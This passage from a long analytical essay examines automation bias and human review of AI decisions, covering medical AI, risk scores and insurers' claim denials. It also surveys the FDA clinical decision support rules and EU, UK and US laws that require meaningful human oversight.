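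A better reason to preserve the skill is that doctors need it to notice what the AI misses in routine use. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the study, cite research in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on. They think doctors may be waiting for the AI's marks. If so, doctors would catch fewer of the growths the AI doesn't mark, even while it is still in use.

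Suppose the AI fails one morning and a doctor misses an adenoma that she would have found two years earlier. Negligence law would still compare her, like the radiologist, with a competent colleague. But she may not have known that her skill had faded, because a missed adenoma gives no sign at the time. The hospital could have known, since it decides when the AI is on and can compare hundreds of examinations. If it introduced the AI and never measured unaided performance, it should bear much of the responsibility. A manufacturer that withdraws its product also creates some of the risk, which it could easily reduce by giving hospitals a few months' notice.

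### Child-welfare screeners and judges

Officials who use risk scores may never find out whether a decision was right, but a technical fault in one tool gave researchers something close to an experiment with planted errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline staff in Allegheny County who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool gave staff a risk score for each report, and the fault made some scores wrong. The researchers later worked out what the tool should have shown.

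*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a decision aid that miscalculated information about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the tool because they could look up the correct history themselves.

Staff might not do as well with other kinds of error. If the tool had used correct records but given one far too much weight, as the wolf detector did with snow, looking up the history would not have revealed the error. Because even a corrected score is only an estimate, the study can show that staff relied less on faulty scores, but not how often they were right about the children. An agency that wants its staff to answer for these decisions should at least give them access to the records behind the score.

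Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial face a similar problem, because they never learn whether someone they kept in jail would have returned to court. Judges also seem quite willing to ignore risk scores. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a score in 2011, but the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only a little before judges drifted back towards their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a score, and seeing it made little difference to the decisions.

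This independence is useful only if the judges know something the algorithm doesn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better. The estimates depend on assumptions about defendants who stayed in jail, but if they are roughly right, letting every judge override freely makes decisions worse on average, while forbidding overrides would waste the knowledge of the best judges. A court could instead track each judge's overrides and tell the judge the results. Little else holds individual judges to account for a bad override, because American law protects them from being sued over their rulings.

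### Insurers accused of nominal review

In two American lawsuits, patients accuse health insurers of keeping human reviewers in name only. The first concerns PxDx, a program that Cigna uses to compare the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, a company doctor can sign a denial. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

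At 1.2 seconds per claim, the reviews add up to 100 hours of work, whereas one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors must have missed nearly every error that only the file would reveal. The denials could still have been mostly correct, since comparing a bill with a list is simple for a computer. In that case, the doctors' signatures added almost nothing except the appearance of a medical decision.

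The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna has called the lawsuit baseless and says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

Patients have had trouble proving that the program handled their claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Judge Dale Drozd accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. He also rejected some other legal claims as filed too late. An insurer can refuse payment without telling the patient whether a doctor read the file, and the insurer holds the records that would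 show it. In August 2026 another plaintiff withdrew, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

The second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used the tool to override doctors and stop paying for care under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public insurance for older people. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

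The complaint also alleges that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. If that is true, a low catch rate would have resulted from company policy rather than the reviewers' automation bias. The complaint further alleges that patients who appealed got more than 90% of the denials reversed, but it estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate of the tool's error rate.

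The remaining claims against UnitedHealth rest on a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On this theory, the company broke its promise if software made the decision, even if the decision was medically correct. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the court allowed the families to seek documents because the dispute is about whether the insurer kept that promise. In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of their request in six of seven categories. Those documents could show what UnitedHealth's clinicians did with the tool's predictions.

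The case was still far from a verdict in May, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset its timetable. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to present expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of the damages they want is how much members overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth was trying to add a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. If the overpayment theory succeeds, the court will in effect have to put a price on human review. In a hypothetical example, a plan costs $100 a month with decisions by clinicians and would have sold for only $95 without them. Each member would have overpaid by $5 a month, including members whose claims the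 insurer never denied.

A doctor who signs a batch of insurance denials without opening the files could have read them, so she is using a decision aid badly and deserves some of the blame. Her employer deserves more blame than she does if it gives her more claims than anyone could read. An insurer also has less reason than a hospital to fix the problem, because a hospital may have to pay for a missed tumour, while an insurer saves money on every wrong denial that nobody appeals.

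## How the law regulates clinical decision support software

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. In the United States, whether it is legally a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can check its answers. If it is a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The maker must then report serious injuries and, for most tools that carry more than a low risk, get the FDA's permission before selling them. If it is not a device, the maker needs no FDA permission, and the doctor's own review becomes the main safeguard.

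### The four criteria

Congress set the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the Act, software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
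2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

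The fourth criterion resembles the distinction between a decision aid and a cognitive prosthesis. Congress in effect exempted tools that users could check and left the FDA to regulate the rest. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let users do, so an exempt tool does not become a device because a doctor never checks it.

The first criterion applies whether or not a clinician can check the software. The radiologist's software is a device because it analyses a scan, even though she could look at the same scan herself. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that reads her written findings and proposes a diagnosis from clinical guidelines, provided that she reviews and finalises the result.

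To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state who the software is for and what information it needs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and show the doctor what is known and unknown about the particular patient. The agency gives examples of two programs that rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device, because it identifies the full study reports and points out which studies best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device, though its maker could probably change that by adding both, without changing the program's recommendations.

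### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software counted as a device if it gave one specific recommendation, a risk score for a particular disease, or advice on a time-critical decision, because the FDA considered such software to be directing doctors rather than supporting them. The agency defended this interpretation partly by citing automation bias.

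On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a more lenient version of its guidance, which it replaced with a corrected version on 29 January. A tool that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The tool is still legally a device, so the agency could later decide to enforce the rules without asking Congress.

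The evidence gives some support for dropping the preference for lists. Among the radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues tested, those who saw five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong advice more often than those who saw only one. A list may seem to leave the decision to the doctor while making it harder to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. The new policy's weakness is that the maker has to judge, at least at first, when only one option is appropriate. If a program wrongly rules out the alternatives, the mistake will look like a case with one clear answer.

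The revision also moved automation bias and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from two pages. Time-critical tools are still devices, but the main reason is now that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, not that the software is too forceful.

### A heart-risk calculator with a 24-hour deadline

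In one FDA example, a program predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for this program, but will if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

Suppose the first version gives a patient's ten-year risk as 18%. The doctor can look at each input, repeat the blood pressure reading, compare the result with a published guideline and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the second version gives a 3% risk by tomorrow, the doctor can see the same inputs just as easily but has to decide now whether to admit the patient to hospital.

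Doctors have guidelines for long-term risk but no familiar way to work out tomorrow's risk from the same four facts, so they could see everything the program used and still be unable to tell whether 3% was right. This is a better reason for treating the versions differently than lack of time, since reading four inputs takes about a minute. A mistake about the next ten years also leaves time for a second opinion.

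The guidance does not specify where the boundary lies between these two horizons. The FDA is lenient towards a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it regulates one that predicts hospital admission for heart failure, for which the guidance gives no period. The maker of a program that predicts events over the next two weeks would have to guess which example is closer or ask the agency.

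### Patients, caregivers and doctors outside their field

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, because the exclusion covers only tools for health care professionals. The FDA gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and planned exercise. A newly diagnosed patient might miss a tenfold dosing error that a nurse might notice. The rule is therefore strictest where users are least able to check the software, which makes sense because someone else then has to test it.

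The protection has gaps. Under other policies, the FDA does not regulate many low-risk health apps. Whether a product is a medical device also depends on its intended purpose, so a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about insulin may be using a product that nobody has offered or tested as one.

The line between patients and professionals is also a crude measure of who can check the software's answers. The guidance counts anyone licensed to provide health care as a professional, including nurses, social workers and laboratory technologists. It recommends explanations that the intended user can understand, but a maker can list its intended users simply as physicians. The same exclusion then applies whether a cardiologist or a dermatologist asks about a rare skin disease, although only the dermatologist may be able to spot a bad answer. The study of OpenEvidence found that clinicians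 commonly ask questions outside their field.

### Professionals who can review but do not

The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that professionals who can review a recommendation will rely mainly on their own judgment. Experiments provide little support for this assumption. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had training in evaluating AI output and more than 12 minutes for each case, yet errors planted in the recommendations still lowered their scores. The FDA's approach encourages explaining the recommendation, but explanations can make people accept wrong advice as well as right advice.

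The FDA's definition of automation bias includes omissions, but a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation only if the software makes one. If a program that checks for dangerous drug combinations gives no warning because a pair is missing from its database, the doctor has nothing to review. The FDA recommends telling users about missing data, and a note that the program could not find one of the drugs would help, but the program can show such a note only if it detects that the data is missing.

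The guidance also deals with time mainly in terms of urgency and has little on workload. A doctor who receives 40 recommendations a day and needs two minutes to review each one would need 80 minutes, which few doctors can spare. If none of the 40 decisions is urgent, every tool could still qualify for the exclusion.

A better test would measure how users respond to the software's output. Suppose two programs are each wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases and have equally good documentation. Doctors correct 60% of the first program's errors and 20% of the second's, so 16 wrong decisions remain with the first and 32 with the second. Both programs would get the same result under the fourth criterion. The FDA mentions that some makers may need to do usability testing. It could ask them to plant errors in those tests and report how often users catch the errors and how often they override correct output.

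Industry critics, by contrast, say the FDA has too little evidence of automation bias to justify regulating software that Congress may have meant to exempt. The only source the agency cites for automation bias is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support, published by an aerospace institute. Neither automation bias nor urgency appears in the Act. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a court would now decide for itself what the fourth criterion means.

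The objection is right about the footnote, but there is plenty of newer evidence for automation bias, including among doctors. Most of it comes from unhurried tasks such as grading mammograms or diagnosing written cases, so it casts more doubt on the exclusion for tools that are not urgent than on the FDA's treatment of urgent ones. Companies that ask the agency for better evidence may therefore weaken the case for that exclusion. These experiments rarely varied the time available, so they give less support to the claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. But the FDA hardly needs that claim, because a doctor who has no time cannot review a recommendation, whether biased or not.

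The case for excluding a program from FDA regulation is strongest when the program is accurate and its errors are mild. A reliable drug-interaction warning, for example, can prevent far more harm than it causes even if doctors never open the studies behind it, and a long approval process would delay that benefit. The statutory test, however, is whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, and the maker has to present the doctor as the one who decides. That presentation could later help the maker blame the doctor, much as Elish describes in aviation.

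### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes the criteria harder to apply, because a conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

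The proposed framework has two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the agency's examples. Software that only gives information carries a low risk when it suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy, but a high risk when it advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

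There is no separate axis for the user's ability to check an output, but that ability may affect the second axis. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients may be less able to judge an output. The agency raises a similar question about generalists who use tools in place of specialists, and notes that this resembles the Cures Act's criterion of independent review. If the FDA adopted the idea, it would no longer treat the cardiologist with the question about skin disease as equal to a dermatologist.

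Perhaps no user can check the output of some functions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of software that takes measurements or processes signals and diagnostic tests. Even an excellent doctor can judge only whether a patient's reported potassium level is plausible, so the program that reports it is a prosthesis for everyone who uses it. Hall Render also reports the FDA's view that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction any less directive. If so, a maker could not lower its product's risk rating just by mentioning another person who might catch an error.

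The FDA would count both missed cases and unnecessary visits as errors when software tells people whether to seek care. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult an app, and 20 of them are having a heart attack. One app sends 200 people to hospital, including 18 of the 20. Another sends everyone. The second app catches the two heart attacks the first misses, but it causes 798 more unnecessary visits, or 399 for each extra heart attack caught. Many people would accept that trade for heart attacks, but not for a mild rash. A maker that fears only lawsuits over missed cases has little reason to care about the unnecessary visits.

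The FDA suggests testing the software before sale in a way similar to how medicine assesses doctors. Makers would first test the finished product on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested information would count as a safety failure, and the communication benchmark would cover automation bias. Makers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example in a "shadow deployment", where the software runs in a hospital but nobody treating patients sees its output. A shadow deployment is a good way to measure the software's accuracy, but it cannot measure how doctors respond to the software's mistakes, because they never see them.

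The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one population, while monitoring keeps finding errors. Innolitics has an interest in cheaper approval, but its argument is persuasive. If a program makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 uses, a test with 1,000 cases has about a 61% chance of missing it.

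Monitoring also leaves patients at risk, because it detects errors only after the program has made them. Suppose the same program is used 100,000 times a month and makes 50 dangerous errors. If independent clinicians review 1% of uses, they will see one of these errors every two months on average, and about 100 patients will typically have received dangerous advice by the time they see the first. Monitoring on this scale could catch common errors quickly, but to catch rare and serious ones quickly, the FDA would have to require a much larger sample or a way of selecting suspicious cases.

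Many of these products run on a general model from another company, which may change it without warning. The FDA suggests letting the model's developer file confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications. Hall Render explains that such a filing would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The proposal would therefore give the FDA more information about the model without making its developer share responsibility for the device. The agency also asks how makers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide the work of monitoring.

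### Responses to the discussion paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments on generative AI medical devices, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Health care providers argued that the makers should be responsible because they are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The telemedicine group ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

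This is Calabresi's argument about the cheapest cost avoider, made by people who would benefit from it. It is convincing when applied to the software's accuracy, since no clinic could run thousands of test cases on every product. It is less convincing when applied to the time doctors get to review each answer, because the hospital controls that.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including makers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. This worry seems reasonable given the heart-risk calculator, since a company could avoid regulation by lengthening the prediction period, even if doctors used the result for the same urgent decisions.

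The Chamber also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It compares a tool that collects information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication, and the first is clearly safer. But the Chamber also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and a reviewer reduces the risk only by the share of errors they catch. The FDA should ask for evidence of what share reviewers catch before it lowers a product's risk rating.

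Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports. In the United States, individual states rather than the FDA license doctors. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should neither regulate these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away and notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices.

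### Transparency in health records

A doctor who cannot judge a particular answer can still ask how well the tool has performed. A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, was meant to make this easier for tools inside electronic health records. From January 2025, companies with federally certified record software had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its training data, test results and any checks for fairness. The rule applied whether or not the tool was a medical device, so it covered some software that the FDA does not review. It did not require the same information about tools that a hospital bought from other companies.

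In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on software companies. The proposal does not change companies' duties unless it becomes a final rule. The argument for removal is that a doctor with ten minutes for each patient will not read 31 entries about a risk score. But a hospital choosing software for 500 doctors needs to read them only once. Without the requirements, a large hospital could still demand the information in its contract, but a small clinic might not have the bargaining power.

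### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool that does. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the duty concerning these tools in place.

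A formula for kidney function shows why review by individual doctors is not enough. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised a result of 18 to almost 21, and patients in the United States generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below. The formula was public and any doctor could have checked the arithmetic, so it would have done well on a test of independent review. Yet laboratories kept reporting race-adjusted results for years, until a national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021.

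The duty under Section 1557 falls on the organisation that uses the tool, which can examine results across thousands of patients, and not on the software's maker as such. When the government judges whether an organisation made reasonable efforts, it may consider the organisation's size and what the maker told it about the tool. Removing the transparency requirements would therefore weaken this duty, because a clinic could more easily say it did not know race was an input. The duty to look for such inputs does not cover tools that use something closely related to race, such as a postcode, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to them.

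### The European Union

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment for individual patients, even if a professional can review its reasoning. The European Court of Justice applied a similar earlier law in December 2017, when it held that a program for checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations and excessive doses was a device. The FDA, by contrast, lists warnings about drug interactions among the software functions that are not devices, provided that doctors can review the basis for the warnings.

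The regulation then sorts devices by risk. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, the second-lowest class. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and in class III, the highest, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess the maker's work before a product in class IIa or above goes on sale. AI systems that need this assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, which adds a requirement for human oversight.

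A literal reading of this rule would put much software in class III, since many wrong medical decisions can kill someone. Official EU guidance avoids that by basing the class on both how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output determines what happens next. The resulting grid resembles the one the FDA proposed in 2026. The heart-risk calculator would probably be in at least class IIa whether it predicted risk over ten years or 24 hours, though the 24-hour prediction could put it in a higher class.

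The European approach fits the evidence on automation bias better, because an outside body examines the software even if doctors are supposed to check every answer. Its disadvantage is the cost of assessing simple tools that doctors could safely use unassessed, which may lead a small company not to sell such a tool in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software into lower classes. The safety of any such change for patients depends mainly on whether the software it releases from outside assessment is accurate enough to use when the doctor doesn't check.

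## Laws that require a human to review AI decisions

In most places, software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates can be sold without prior approval, unlike many medical devices. Many lawmakers have instead required a person to review its output.

A human-in-the-loop requirement can demand that a person be present, for example to sign each refusal, or that the person be able to catch errors, which takes authority, knowledge, access to the evidence and enough time. Only that ability raises the share of errors caught, but it is harder to write into a statute and much harder to prove than a signature, which an inspector can confirm in seconds.

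The table shows how six laws stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the reviewer needs | When review happens | Evidence that it was real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to regulators | On request, after the decision | No specific record |
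| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (since February 2026) | Much the same | Training, understanding of the system, and authority to change the decision, according to draft guidance | On request, after the decision | A record of the person's involvement, according to draft guidance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Competence, training, authority and support | While the system is in use | The maker's documentation and the system's logs |
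| California SB 1120 (since January 2025) | Health insurers' decisions to deny, delay or change care as not medically necessary | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | Before the decision | Regulators can inspect the tool |
| Illinois therapy law (since August 2025) | AI-generated therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans | A professional licence | Before use | No specific record |
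| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Unfavourable decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and housing | Training, authority, the primary evidence and information about the tool | On request, after the decision | Compliance records kept for three years |

None of the six sets a minimum time for a review or requires anyone to measure the reviewer's catch rate.

### Solely automated decisions

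Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to an important decision "based solely on automated processing". A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

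Green pointed out that an organisation can try to get around the word "solely" by having someone click a button. If a lender could do that, the applicant would lose those rights, so European regulators have long held that token human involvement is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same view of Uber, whose staff had played a part in shutting drivers out of the app for alleged fraud. The court treated the decisions as automated because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was more than symbolic.

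In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. Under that argument, the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it at all.

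After SCHUFA, how much a person relied on the software matters more than whether a person took part. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. That is good evidence of reliance but not proof, since bankers who examined every application thoroughly might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to make automated decisions easier, as part of a wider package on data law. The package was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

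### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

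The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, explains this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision. A bank that sets credit limits automatically, and has a person review them only when a customer objects, is therefore making solely automated decisions. Spot checks are not enough either, because no person reviews the other decisions.

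This is a sensible way to decide who gets the legal safeguards, but it may be a poor way to use reviewers' time. A bank with 10,000 decisions and 200 hours of staff time could review each decision for 72 seconds, or it could review only the 1,000 most doubtful for 12 minutes each, which might catch more errors. The other 9,000 decisions would then be solely automated. British law now permits most such decisions, so the bank could do this openly and offer those customers the safeguards.

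The guidance is not yet settled. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

California's new privacy rules also exempt decisions with real human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

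### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Human review does not exempt a system from the Act. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

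Article 14 requires that a system enable its overseers to interpret its output correctly, to disregard or reverse that output, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a fairly weak remedy. In Skitka's experiment, a short lesson on automation bias helped students reject wrong instructions but did not reduce omission errors.

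The strictest provision concerns facial recognition and other remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though legislation can waive this for the police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because the second person may catch errors the first missed. If each independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but if the second sees the first one's approval and repeats it, they still catch only 60%.

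These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. Until 2 December 2027, the AI Act does not require European lenders to appoint a competent overseer for their credit scores.

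### Insurers' doctors and therapists

Under California's SB 1120, a health insurer may use AI to help assess a request for treatment, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

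This addresses the reviewer's ability better than a general duty to have "a human" review the case, because a dermatologist may not be competent to judge a request for heart surgery. It also makes hurried signatures like those ProPublica reported at Cigna unlawful in principle, though a regulator would have to find them in the insurer's own records. State insurance law generally does not apply to Medicare Advantage or employers' self-funded plans, so the act does not protect many Californians.

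Illinois went further in August 2025, requiring human review of some uses of AI in therapy and banning others. Licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks if they keep full responsibility for its output, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Businesses may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

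The prohibition makes sense where review would come too late. A therapist can correct a treatment plan later, but not what a chatbot has already told a suicidal client. The prohibition disadvantages people who cannot find or afford a therapist, some of whom might do better with a good program than with nothing. The law does not define "review" for treatment plans, so a therapist who skims 20 plans at the end of the day could claim to have complied.

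### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It largely exempts health care providers and devices under FDA oversight, so it would not give the radiologist's patient a right to a second reading.

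In Colorado, a person can ask for "meaningful human review" of an unfavourable decision that an automated tool materially influenced, to the extent that such a review is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output", whereas the AI Act only calls for overseers to be aware of the tendency to do so.

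Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes draft rules that the state's attorney general issued in August. They call for a reviewer who is free from pressure by managers and, where feasible, independent of the original decision-maker. The draft would presume that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. The act's main duties begin in January even if the rules are not final.

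The hardest issue is deciding when a tool has "materially influenced" a decision. A revised draft from 6 October would presume that it had if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the tool's conclusion. In the Chamber's view, this removes the incentive to review at all.

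The objection has some force. If a loan officer follows the score in refusing 1,000 people and would have refused 900 of them without it, the presumption is wrong about those 900. But the lender can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information, and the lender holds that evidence. This gives it a reason to do real reviews and document them. If it cannot rebut the presumption, it must give the applicant an explanation and perhaps a second look, which is not a severe penalty.

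Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as saying it plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". At the October hearing on the rules, the privacy group EPIC and other consumer advocates asked for stronger ones.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

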